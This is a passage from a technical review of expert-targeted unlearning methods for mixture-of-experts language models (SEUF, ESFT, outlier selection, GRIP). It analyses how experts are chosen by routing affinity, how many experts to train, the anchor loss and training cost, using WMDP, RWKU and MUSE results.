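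### Gating scores and the size of the output

An expert's contribution depends on the size of its output as well as its gating score, which is the weight applied to that output. Suppose one expert has a gating score of 0.4 and an output vector of length 1, while another has a gating score of 0.2 and an output vector of length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.4 and 1.0, so ranking them by gating score puts them in the wrong order.

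Zhuang and colleagues checked for this on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, again using WMDP. They ranked experts by gating score alone and by gating score multiplied by output, then computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 1.0 across layers, both for all experts and for the top six. They suggest that training leads experts to produce outputs of compatible size.

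The average correlation of 1.0 is reassuring, but it is reported to only one decimal place. With six experts, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.943. If the reported value is rounded, two neighbours could have swapped places in 22 of the model's 26 expert layers and the average would still round to 1.0. The check rules out large disagreements between the rankings, but the top-ranked expert could still differ.

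It also covers only one model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studies six others, including Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and scores the individual neurons inside experts. To calculate a neuron's contribution, it multiplies the expert's routing weight, the neuron's activation, and the vector of weights through which the neuron affects the output. The affinity score includes only the routing weight. Even the full product measures how much a component adds to the hidden state, which may differ from how much it affects the answer.

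### Unlearning with a random expert

If the affinity score identifies where the knowledge is, training the top expert should work much better than training a random one. Zhuang and colleagues compared the two using RMU. Lower forget scores are better, down to 0.25 on WMDP and 0 on RWKU.

| Model and test | Forget score, original | Forget score, random expert | Forget score, top expert | MMLU, random expert | MMLU, top expert |
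|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | 0.419 | 0.351 | 0.254 | 0.595 | 0.535 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | 0.380 | 0.272 | 0.286 | 0.518 | 0.542 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU | 0.424 | 0.211 | 0.072 | 0.592 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RWKU | 0.538 | 0.118 | 0.013 | 0.518 | 0.539 |

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that selecting an expert at random produces too little forgetting, citing Qwen1.5-MoE's results on WMDP. Training the random expert removed about 40% of the model's margin above chance, while training the top-scoring expert removed nearly all of it. Training the random expert also left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, so stronger training might have produced more forgetting, with some loss of utility.

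On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training the random expert removed slightly more of the WMDP knowledge than training the top expert, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy more. On RWKU, training the top expert gave better results on both measures for both models. Overall, the results favour selection by affinity, but each comes from a single run, and another random choice of expert could have given a very different result.

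In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training one randomly chosen expert removed 83% of the margin above chance on WMDP and 78% of the original score on RWKU. This is harder to explain if forgetting depends on finding the right expert, because a random expert is very unlikely to hold most of what the model knows about either subject. RMU can still lower the score by adding noise to the hidden states that later layers receive.

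Zhuang and colleagues do not state whether the random runs included their anchor loss, a training term that pushes the router to keep choosing the selected expert. If those runs did include it, the router may have learned to send forget-set tokens to an expert that previously received few of them, giving that expert more influence than it had in the original model.

A low forget score after training an expert therefore does not show that the expert held the knowledge. The routers-only runs described earlier also brought accuracy on WMDP down to about chance, without changing any expert.

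### Affinity and the loss of utility

Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether targeting experts with higher affinity scores preserves more utility. They took the top expert from each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ranked these experts by affinity, and reported results for seven of them on RWKU. They compared MMLU accuracy at what they describe as the same level of forgetting.

| Affinity score of the trained expert | MMLU after unlearning |
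|---|---|
| 0.211 | 0.549 |
| 0.196 | 0.548 |
| 0.170 | 0.545 |
| 0.112 | 0.545 |
| 0.094 | 0.544 |
| 0.084 | 0.426 |
| 0.062 | 0.236 |

They conclude that a sufficiently high affinity score is important for preserving utility. But MMLU accuracy does not fall steadily with affinity. It drops by only 0.004 between the first and fifth rows, although affinity falls by more than half, and then by 0.118 between the fifth and sixth, where affinity falls by 0.010.

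Each row also comes from a different layer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of affinity from the effect of the layer. The two are probably related, since Wang and colleagues found that this model's routing was more concentrated in the middle layers for most of their tasks. Top experts with low affinity may therefore come mostly from early or late layers. An edit in an early layer changes the input to many later routers, which could harm utility whatever the expert's affinity. Training several experts from the same layer, one at a time, would be a fairer test.

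Choosing experts with high affinity could still be useful, even if the score does not indicate where knowledge is stored. An expert that processes few forget-set tokens, or processes them with small gating weights, may need larger changes to produce the same amount of forgetting, and larger changes are more likely to harm its performance on other text.

It is also unclear which unlearning objective produced the table's figures and how closely the forgetting was matched. The caption names RMU, but the first MMLU value, 0.5485, is identical to the paper's main result for gradient ascent on this model and test, while the main result for RMU is 0.5388. The caption also gives the common forget score as about 0.25, which is the ideal value for WMDP rather than RWKU, and the gradient ascent run with that MMLU value had a forget score of 0.

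### What routing reveals about stored knowledge

Text on a narrow subject can depend heavily on one expert without that expert being devoted to the subject. Suppose an expert processes 50% of cybersecurity tokens and 5% of other tokens, and cybersecurity makes up 1% of all text. Of the tokens that reach the expert, the share about cybersecurity is

$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.01}{0.50 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.09$$

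More than 90% of the expert's work concerns something other than the subject. The affinity score measures how much the model uses the expert for the subject, but gives little information about what else the expert does.

Evidence from other models suggests that experts do cover many unrelated subjects. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features that ideally each represent one concept. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predict when the router will select it. They generated a description of each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

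Under this test, an expert that handled a single domain would have all 20 of its features in one cluster. Random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 clusters. The actual average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, so experts are more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. One cluster is a strict standard, since a broad field such as medicine could span several of the 50 clusters. The averages come from one late layer in each model, and neither model is used in the main unlearning experiments.

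Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why unrelated subjects might share an expert. Subjects that rarely appear together interfere less when they use the same weights. Training also commonly includes a load-balancing term that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to send tokens from the same subject to different experts.

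This is compatible with the concentrated routing that Wang and colleagues found, because text on one subject can be routed mostly to a few experts while each of those experts handles many subjects. Their tasks differed in language and format as well as in the knowledge required. The tokens that used the selected experts most included numerals in the mathematics task, words such as "plaintiff" and "defendant" in the legal task, and the programming keyword "const" in the code task, which they take to be key words for each task. The same pattern could arise if routers respond largely to vocabulary, in which case a high affinity score on cybersecurity text might partly reflect code and technical terms that harmless text also contains.

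*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures an expert's specialisation separately in the tokens the router sends to it and in the words its output makes more likely. An expert specialised in a subject should score high on both. Affinity scores measure only the first, so an expert that receives cybersecurity text but mainly helps with grammar could still rank first.

Removing an expert gives more direct evidence of what it contributes. Jin and colleagues did this after training their added experts to take over hazardous biology knowledge. On Intern-S2, removing the eight added experts from each layer lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing eight original experts chosen at random from each layer left it at 78.9%, averaged over five such choices. MMLU accuracy was about the same in both cases. The added experts therefore mattered for the hazardous knowledge,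 but they had been trained to hold it, so the test does not show that routing scores can find such experts in an unmodified model.

The ranking leaves out the shared experts, which may also hold some of the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. In fine-tuning experiments by Wang and colleagues, training only the shared experts raised the average task score from about 34 to 47.4, compared with 49.4 for the selected routed experts. Shared experts can therefore learn much of what a task requires.

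## Choosing how many experts to train, and in which layers

Ranking the experts does not determine how many of them to train. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) claimed in the full title of *UOE*, the preprint of the SEUF paper, that unlearning one expert is enough. In the 2025 conference version, Zhuang and colleagues rephrased the title as a question and referred in the new abstract to the most engaged "experts", in the plural, but their experiments still train one expert by default.

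Training too few experts could leave much of the target knowledge in place. Training more experts can update more of the weights that process the forget set, but it also risks damaging more unrelated knowledge. The choice of layer matters too, because an edit in one layer can change the routing in every later layer.

### Four selection rules

This example uses an invented model with three expert layers, six experts per layer and K = 2. We assume the router always gives its two selected experts a weight of 0.5 each. An expert's affinity score is therefore half its activation frequency, so one table works for rules based on either measure.

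| Affinity score | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Layer 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Layer 3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

By default, SEUF trains the expert with the highest affinity score in the whole model, which is 2A.

A developer can also train the top M experts, chosen either from one layer or from all layers. With M = 3, choosing only from layer 2 gives 2A, 2B and 2C, although 2C processes little of the forget set. Ranking all 18 experts together gives 2A, 3A and 3B. Zhuang and colleagues considered the single-layer version because, when several layers are trained, edits in one can change which experts are selected in another.

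ESFT, the fine-tuning method of Wang and colleagues, selects experts in every layer. As Xie and colleagues describe it, ESFT selects experts in ranked order within each layer until their affinity scores total more than a threshold p. With p = 0.4, it selects five experts: one each in layers 2 and 3, and three in layer 1 (0.19 + 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.54). It selects the most experts in the layer where routing is most even, which is where the forget set depends least on any particular expert. With p = 0.1, it selects only the top expert in each layer.

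Xie and colleagues instead select statistical outliers. They pool the activation frequencies of all experts in all layers, find the first and third quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and train every expert whose frequency is at least

$$\tau_f = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

In the example, the lower and upper quartiles of the affinity scores are 0.08 and 0.19, so the threshold is 0.19 + 1.5 × 0.11 = 0.355. Experts 2A and 3A qualify, and no expert in layer 1 does. The activation frequencies are double the affinity scores, so using them would double the threshold and select the same experts. Unlike the other rules, this one doesn't fix the number of experts or how they are distributed over the layers.

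The rules select very different numbers of experts on real models. With p = 0.15, the setting that Zhuang and colleagues used, ESFT trains 2.86% of the parameters in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (roughly 50 experts, or about two per layer), while SEUF trains 0.06%. On Qwen1.5-MoE, ESFT trains 3.13% (again roughly 50 experts) and SEUF trains 0.06%. On Mixtral, ESFT trains 14% (about 34 experts, or one per layer) and SEUF trains 0.41%.

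The number of experts that the outlier rule selects depends on how activation frequencies are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, the rule would select about 0.35% of the experts, or six of the 1,664 routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If they followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, the rule would select about 5%, or 80 experts. Routing on the WMDP forget set is long-tailed, so the true number is probably closer to 80 than to six.

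### One, three or six experts

Zhuang and colleagues tested M = 1, 3 and 6 with gradient ascent (GA), using WMDP for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKU for Qwen1.5-MoE. They also tested the top expert together with four shared experts. The table gives MMLU accuracy after unlearning, and the dash marks a value missing from the preprint's table.

| Experts trained | DeepSeek, WMDP | Qwen, RWKU |
|---|---|---|
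| None (original model) | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Top 1 | 0.510 | 0.571 |
| Top 3, same layer | – | 0.370 |
| Top 6, same layer | 0.465 | 0.257 |
| Top 3, across layers | 0.285 | 0.422 |
| Top 6, across layers | 0.257 | 0.387 |
| Top 1 and four shared experts | 0.355 | 0.245 |

Training a single expert preserved the most accuracy on both models, usually by a wide margin. Training six experts across layers reduced DeepSeek's accuracy nearly to chance, and training six in one layer did the same to Qwen. Zhuang and colleagues therefore conclude that unlearning is most effective when only the top expert is trained.

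The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion, because it used GA, which has no retain loss to protect the other knowledge in each added expert. A larger M could have worked better with gradient difference or RMU, which do have a retain loss.

It is also unclear whether the runs forgot equal amounts. Zhuang and colleagues say all the scores were measured at a forget score of about 0.25, but the values for a single expert are identical to those in their main results, where the forget scores are 0.270 for DeepSeek and 0.006 for Qwen. On DeepSeek, the single-expert run may have removed slightly less knowledge than the others. This could explain part of the 0.045 gap between one expert and six in the same layer, but hardly the gaps of more than 0.2. On Qwen, if the larger selections really stopped at 0.25 on RWKU, they lost more accuracy than the single expert while forgetting less, and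 the case for training one expert is stronger than it appears from the table.

### Shared experts

On DeepSeek, training four shared experts along with the top expert reduced MMLU accuracy to 0.355, compared with 0.465 when the additions were five routed experts from the same layer. On Qwen, both selections left accuracy at about chance, so the difference between them means little. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has only two shared experts per layer, so the four trained here must come from more than one layer, unless the selection is mislabeled.

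Zhuang and colleagues attribute the harm to the role of shared experts, since changing one directly affects every token and the common knowledge that expert holds. This is a good reason to leave shared experts out of GA.

It is a weaker reason to leave the shared experts out of unlearning altogether. Every retain token passes through them, so a retain loss would protect them more than it would protect any routed expert.

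### The gradient-interference explanation

To explain why one expert works best, Zhuang and colleagues write the total weight change as a sum over the set $e_M$ of selected experts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i \in e_M} \lambda_i \nabla \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i$ is the gradient update for expert $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is its weight in the sum. They argue that training one expert makes only a small change and causes little interference between gradients. Training several experts in one layer disrupts the model moderately, because the updates may partly cancel out. Training experts in different layers disrupts it widely, because the updates affect different levels of its features.

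If this is right, training experts across layers should do more harm than training the same number in one layer. It did on DeepSeek, where training six experts left MMLU accuracy at 0.257 when they were spread across layers and 0.465 when they were all in one layer. On Qwen the order was reversed, with three experts (0.422 across layers, 0.370 in one) and with six (0.387 and 0.257). The two experiments used different models and different tests, and either difference could have caused the reversal, but the explanation predicts the DeepSeek order in both cases.

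The equation has a problem of its own. Each expert has separate weights, so updates to two experts can't cancel out in the way that two updates to the same weight can. For plain gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx -\eta \sum_{i \in e_M} \lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L} \rVert^2$$

Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so training an additional expert makes the loss fall faster or at the same rate. Experts interfere with each other only when the steps are large enough that changing one expert alters another's gradient.

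This suggests a simpler explanation, though it is an inference. Training six experts at a learning rate suited to one changes the model more at each step, and GA's objective has no lower bound at which training would settle. The model may therefore pass the desired forget score quickly and lose much of its general ability before the next checkpoint. Training larger selections of experts at a lower learning rate would test this.

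The anchor loss may also work poorly when M is greater than 1. It pushes the gating score of every target expert towards 1, but the gating scores in a layer add up to at most 1, so a router can satisfy it for one target expert per layer but not for six. If the runs with several experts included this loss, it would put selections from a single layer at a disadvantage, which fits the results on Qwen but not those on DeepSeek.

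### One expert compared with about fifty

The same paper contains a more demanding test of the claim. Zhuang and colleagues also combined GA with ESFT, which trains experts in every layer. These are the MMLU scores after unlearning:

| Model and test | Original | SEUF (one expert) | ESFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | 0.555 | 0.510 | 0.511 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RWKU | 0.555 | 0.549 | 0.500 |
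| Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | 0.598 | 0.501 | 0.451 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU | 0.598 | 0.571 | 0.443 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, WMDP | 0.689 | 0.636 | 0.639 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, RWKU | 0.689 | 0.671 | 0.674 |

On WMDP, the forget scores of SEUF and ESFT differed by less than 0.02 on every model. SEUF preserved clearly more accuracy in three of the six comparisons, and the two methods were nearly tied in the other three. On Mixtral, ESFT was ahead by 0.002 on WMDP and 0.003 on RWKU, but these differences are far too small to interpret from single runs.

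The DeepSeek result on WMDP is hard to reconcile with the test of M. GA on three experts in different layers lowered MMLU accuracy to 0.285, but GA on roughly 50 experts spread over all the layers left it at 0.511, the same as GA on one expert. With Qwen on RWKU, ESFT also did better than training three or six experts across layers, though much worse than training one. So neither the number of experts nor their spread over layers alone can have caused the collapse.

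ESFT freezes the routers, while SEUF trains the router in each target expert's layer along with the expert. With three target experts in three layers, three routers can change. The anchor loss is meant to limit these changes, but it applies only to the target experts. Trained routers may therefore have caused part of the damage that Zhuang and colleagues attribute to training several experts. This is only a hypothesis, since other settings may also have differed between the runs.

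SEUF's advantage evidently depends more on where it changes the model than on how few parameters it changes. Zhuang and colleagues also tested LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small add-on matrices throughout the model. On Mixtral, LoRA trained 0.26% of the parameters, fewer than SEUF's 0.41%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 0.260 after unlearning on WMDP and 0.230 after unlearning on RWKU.

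### Selecting statistical outliers

Xie and colleagues argue that one expert is too few. In their measurements, the forget set heavily activates several experts in both the DeepSeek and Qwen models. Training only one expert may therefore require a higher learning rate or more steps to remove enough knowledge, and the larger changes reduce utility.

They reran SEUF and ESFT on the chat versions of Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with p = 0.1 for ESFT. Their full method combines outlier selection with a reweighted retain loss, but they also report results for outlier selection alone, with ordinary gradient difference. Their forget score is the average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

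| Experts trained | Qwen forget score | Qwen MMLU | DeepSeek forget score | DeepSeek MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.539 | 0.595 | 0.490 | 0.567 |
| One (SEUF) | 0.261 | 0.492 | 0.283 | 0.455 |
| Top experts in each layer (ESFT) | 0.283 | 0.532 | 0.249 | 0.510 |
| Outliers only | 0.266 | 0.573 | 0.249 | 0.534 |

On DeepSeek, outlier selection removed more of the target knowledge than SEUF and left MMLU accuracy 0.078 higher. On Qwen, the two methods removed about the same amount, and outlier selection left MMLU accuracy 0.082 higher. ESFT also preserved more accuracy than SEUF on both models, whereas Zhuang and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen.

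The training settings make the comparison unfair to SEUF. Xie and colleagues trained SEUF with a learning rate of 0.0002 for 100 steps, which they call its original setting, but the preprint gives a learning rate of 0.0001. They trained ESFT and the outliers at 0.00005, for 200 and 300 steps respectively. Too high a learning rate could by itself explain some of SEUF's lost accuracy. Training only one expert could also explain it, as Xie and colleagues suggest, but they do not report a search over learning rates that would show this.

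Zhuang and colleagues' own results with gradient difference provide a partial check. Training one expert on WMDP left MMLU accuracy at 0.530 on Qwen and 0.490 on DeepSeek. Both scores are better than in the rerun but 0.044 below those from outlier selection. With RMU, one expert reached 0.542 on DeepSeek, slightly above the 0.534 from outlier selection, but forgetting was somewhat weaker on the cybersecurity questions (0.286 accuracy, compared with 0.257). Comparisons between papers are rough, but the choice of objective seems to matter about as much as the choice between one expert and several.

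The two papers also set different tasks. Xie and colleagues report a single MMLU score for biology and cybersecurity, so they appear to have removed the two subjects together, whereas Zhuang and colleagues tested cybersecurity alone. An expert is less likely to be central to both subjects than to one of them.

Outlier selection also works with a different objective. When Xie and colleagues replaced gradient difference with NPO, training only the outliers left MMLU accuracy at 0.577 on Qwen and 0.540 on DeepSeek, whereas whole-model NPO lowered both to about 0.25. However, training only the outliers gave a worse average forget score on Qwen, 0.281 compared with 0.258 for whole-model NPO.

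On the Harry Potter books in MUSE, the advantage over one expert mostly disappears. Xie and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B and obtained these results, on a scale from 0 to 100 for the two knowledge measures:

| Experts trained | Knowledge of the books (lower is better) | Retained knowledge (higher is better) | Privacy leakage (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.8 | 62.5 | 0 |
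| One (SEUF) | 11.4 | 55.5 | 11.2 |
| Top experts in each layer (ESFT) | 26.6 | 58.7 | 10.4 |
| Outliers only | 7.4 | 55.2 | −39.3 |

Outlier selection removed slightly more knowledge of the books than SEUF and retained the same amount of related knowledge, but did much worse on privacy leakage. ESFT retained more related knowledge but left more than half of the target knowledge in place. The selection rules used different learning rates, and the outlier experts were trained for two passes over the data rather than one. On this test, the gain in retained knowledge that Xie and colleagues report for their full method comes from reweighting the retain loss, not from choosing more experts.

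None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of experts. Besides training a different number of experts than SEUF, outlier selection ranks them by a different measure, freezes the routers, and uses a different training schedule. Training only the most active outlier, with everything else unchanged, would have been a more direct test.

### One expert compared with all of them

Zhu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the number of experts by varying it separately from the restriction on the router. They ran RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B with the WMDP cybersecurity material, training either the single expert with the highest affinity or all the experts that the router activates. They tested each choice with a soft penalty, which discourages changes to the routing, and with a hard constraint, which blocks router updates that would change expert selection on retain data.

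The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy rises when an attack sends forget-set questions to the experts that handled them before unlearning. A smaller rise suggests that less knowledge remains in those experts.

| Router restriction | Experts trained | Forget score | MMLU | Routing stability | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | One | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 8 |
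| Soft penalty | All activated | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Hard constraint | One | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Hard constraint | All activated | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 3 |

The best number of experts to train depended on how strictly the routing was constrained. With the soft penalty, training one expert preserved 0.11 more MMLU accuracy than training all of them, which agrees with Zhuang and colleagues. With the hard constraint, training all of them preserved 0.05 more than training one, and also lowered the forget score.

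The recovery figures support the same conclusion. Under the hard constraint, training all activated experts reduced recovery from 7 points to 3. Under the soft penalty, the difference was one point, too small to interpret. Forget scores would not have shown this, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately trained all four versions to about the same forget score.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in the second row to routing drift. They say that training all experts makes the drift worse and that a soft penalty can't prevent it. Their measurements give little support to this explanation. Routing stability was 0.88 when all experts were trained and 0.89 when one was, but MMLU accuracy differed by 0.11. More of the loss may have come from damage to the experts, or from changes in gating scores, which don't affect routing stability as long as the same experts stay in the top K.

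The hard constraint raised MMLU accuracy by only 0.02 when one expert was trained, compared with 0.18 when all were. Training one expert changes fewer weights, so there is less loss of accuracy for the constraint to prevent.

The soft version may not reproduce SEUF exactly, because Zhu and colleagues describe its penalty as acting on the router's weights, whereas SEUF's anchor loss acts on the gating scores. They also compare training one expert with just one alternative, training all activated experts. Training five, 20 or 50 carefully chosen experts under the hard constraint might preserve even more accuracy, or it might leave more of the target knowledge in the model.

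### When to train one expert and when to train several

The results conflict less once we account for how each paper treats the routers and the retain loss. The explanation below is an inference, because none of the three papers varies the number of experts while keeping the objective, the routers and the training schedule fixed.

Training one expert looks safest when the objective has no retain loss, or when only a soft penalty limits changes to the routers. Under these conditions, training several experts greatly reduced accuracy in the tests of M, as did training all of them in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. A developer who has no suitable retain text, and so has to use GA, should probably start with one expert.

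Training several selected experts seems the better choice when the objective includes a retain loss and the routers are frozen, as in the outlier experiments on WMDP. This does not extend to training every expert, because freezing the routers did not protect MMLU accuracy when Zhu and colleagues did that. Training a small group probably changes the hidden states so little that frozen routers still work, while training every expert requires some way to keep the selection of experts from changing.

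On Mixtral, training one expert in total worked almost the same as training one per layer, so training just one is preferable because it takes less compute. This comparison used only gradient ascent (GA).

The rerun on biology and cybersecurity fits the idea that a broad forget set needs more experts than a narrow one, but RWKU counts against it. RWKU's forget set covers 100 people with little in common, yet training one expert preserved more accuracy than ESFT on both Qwen and DeepSeek. For a new forget set, the distribution of activation frequencies is probably a better guide than the subject matter. SEUF's rule is favoured if one expert is activated far more often than the rest, and training a group of experts is favoured if several are.

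There is less evidence on which layers to choose. Training experts in only one layer worked better on DeepSeek and worse on Qwen, and ESFT's edits to every layer did no extra harm to DeepSeek on WMDP. Zhuang and colleagues mention that the experts SEUF selected in both models lie deeper than the fifth to seventh layers, which they had trained when applying RMU without SEUF. A deeper edit can disturb fewer later routers, which may partly explain why training a single expert did so little damage. If so, a developer choosing between two experts with similar scores should prefer the one in the later layer.

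## Training the selected expert while the routing holds

After a developer selects a target expert, training has to change that expert while the router keeps sending it the forget-set tokens. SEUF adds a loss term for this purpose. GRIP, by Zhu and colleagues, either restricts how the routers can change during training or corrects them afterwards.

### SEUF step by step

The algorithm of Zhuang and colleagues ranks the experts by affinity score and selects the top M (one by default). It then trains only the selected expert and the router in its layer, minimising a combined loss.

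The frozen parts include the attention weights, the shared experts, all other routed experts and the routers in all other layers. The router in the target's layer is a single matrix, so training can change the routing vectors of all the experts in that layer.

The combined loss adds one term to the usual unlearning objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r) + \alpha\, L_{\text{anchor}}$$

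Any of the four objectives can supply the forget loss $\ell_f$ and the retain loss $\ell_r$. The anchor loss acts on the router, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Zhuang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for GDIFF and NPO, and found that $\alpha = 1$ worked best. Their other settings differ between whole-model training and SEUF:

| Setting | Without SEUF | With SEUF |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (GA, GDIFF, NPO) | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
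| Batch size (GA, GDIFF, NPO) | 4 | 16 |
| RMU steering coefficient, Qwen1.5-MoE | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| RMU steering coefficient, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 30,000 | 32,000 |

The steering coefficient multiplies RMU's random vector. Zhuang and colleagues changed it because SEUF's target experts are in deeper layers. RMU's loss at one layer produces no gradient for later layers, so a developer has to apply the loss at or after the target expert's layer. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, which is probably why deeper layers need a larger coefficient.

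SEUF's advantage over whole-model training may come partly from these settings, since larger batches give less noisy gradients. Zhuang and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best balance between forgetting and utility for each method, so all the results look somewhat better than they would under a fixed stopping rule.

### Trained parameters and computing cost

The reported 0.06% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is easy to check. According to *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), the model has 27 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. An expert consists of three weight matrices that connect the hidden state to an inner layer. If that inner layer has a width of 1,408, one expert and its router have

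$$3 \times 2{,}048 \times 1{,}408 + 64 \times 2{,}048 \approx 8.8 \text{ million weights}$$

This is 0.056% of the model, which rounds to the reported figure. The result hardly depends on the assumed width. The model has 26 expert layers with 66 experts each (64 routed and two shared), or 1,716 experts in total. Even if the experts held all of the model's parameters, each would hold only 0.058%.

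LoRA trained 0.92% of the parameters, about 16 times as many as SEUF, and ESFT trained 2.86%, about 50 times as many.

Computation falls far less than the number of trained parameters, which drops by a factor of about 1,800. Every training token still has to pass through the whole model. As a rule of thumb, this forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter. The backward pass takes about four, two to carry the gradient back through the layers and two to calculate the weight gradients. SEUF avoids nearly all the weight gradients, and it can stop the backward pass at the target's layer. With a target halfway up the model, that leaves about three of the original six operations.

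Fine-tuning results support this estimate. ESFT trains experts in every layer, so backpropagation must run through almost the whole model, and the expected saving is at most a third. Wang and colleagues found that ESFT cut training time by up to 30% and storage by up to 90% compared with training the whole model.

Memory savings are larger. An optimiser such as AdamW keeps two running averages for each trained weight. At four bytes per number, these would take about 126 GB for all of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but only 70 MB for one expert and its router. The model's weights still take about 31 GB at two bytes each. NPO and RMU also compare the model with its original version. Because SEUF changes only the expert and its router, a developer could store original copies of just those two parts.

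### How a target expert stops learning

An expert that drops out of the top K for a token has a gating score of zero, so it gets no gradient from that token. If the router used to send 30% of forget-set tokens to the target expert and now sends 3%, the target trains on a tenth as many tokens.

SEUF freezes the other experts' weights, which prevents the damage that occurs when unlearning moves from expert to expert. The router can still take a shortcut by sending tokens away from the target expert, which then keeps its remaining knowledge.

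With only one target expert, a developer could prevent this by freezing the expert's router. SEUF already freezes every layer before the target's, so the router receives the same hidden states as in the original model. If the router is frozen too, it selects the same experts for every token throughout training. The target can lose tokens only because SEUF trains the router, and it is unclear what training the router adds. Freezing the routers failed for Zhu and colleagues when they trained all the experts, but in that experiment edits in early layers changed the hidden states that later routers received.

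Editing the target expert changes the hidden states passed to later layers, so routing in those layers can shift even if the router in the expert's own layer is frozen. The anchor loss doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to that layer.

### The anchor loss

For one token, the anchor loss compares the gating scores in the target's layer with a fixed pattern:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i - a_i)^2$$

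Here $a_i$ is 1 for the target expert and 0 for every other expert. Suppose DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router gives the target a gating score of 0.20 and its five other selected experts scores of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. The remaining 58 routed experts have scores of zero and add nothing, so the loss is

$$(0.20-1)^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.06^2 + 0.04^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.64 + 0.022 = 0.662$$

The next table compares this with three ways in which the routing could change:

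| Routing for the token | Target's score | Other selected experts' scores | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.662 |
| Router replaces all five other experts | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.662 |
| Target takes most of the weight | 0.90 | 0.02 each | 0.012 |
| Target drops out | 0 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.033 |

The anchor loss keeps the target expert active but does not preserve the original routing. Replacing the other five experts leaves the loss unchanged, while giving almost all the weight to the target reduces it to nearly zero. The loss is lowest when the target is the only routed expert that contributes, so a large enough $\alpha$ would push the router away from the original routing.

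The formula also does not specify which tokens the anchor loss applies to. Applying it to forget-set tokens would serve its purpose, but including retain tokens would send ordinary text to the expert that unlearning is damaging.

There is a further weakness if the zeros for unselected experts are part of the loss, as the formula implies. Let $z$ be the target's raw score, before the softmax. When the softmax runs over all the experts, as in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ works out as

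$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{anchor}}}{\partial z} = -2\,g\,L_{\text{anchor}}$$

as long as the target, with gating score $g$, is in the top K. In the example, this gives −0.26, a strong push towards a higher score. After the target drops out, its own term in the loss is stuck at 1, and the derivative becomes $-2s\,(L_{\text{anchor}} - 1)$, where $s$ is its softmax value before selection. With $s = 0.015$, this is only about −0.001. The anchor loss can help keep the target selected, but once the router has stopped selecting it for a token, the loss does little to bring it back. A version that used the softmax values before selection would keep a stronger pull, about −0.03 in this case.

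Zhuang and colleagues tested four values of $\alpha$ with GA on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using the facts about famous people in RWKU:

| Weight of the anchor loss ($\alpha$) | Forget score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.5435 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.5485 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.5471 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.5468 |

They conclude that SEUF is robust to the choice of $\alpha$. The table gives equally little evidence that the anchor loss matters. Adding it with a weight of 1 raised MMLU accuracy by 0.005, or about 70 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. Each row is a single run, so rerunning the same setting might change the score by as much.

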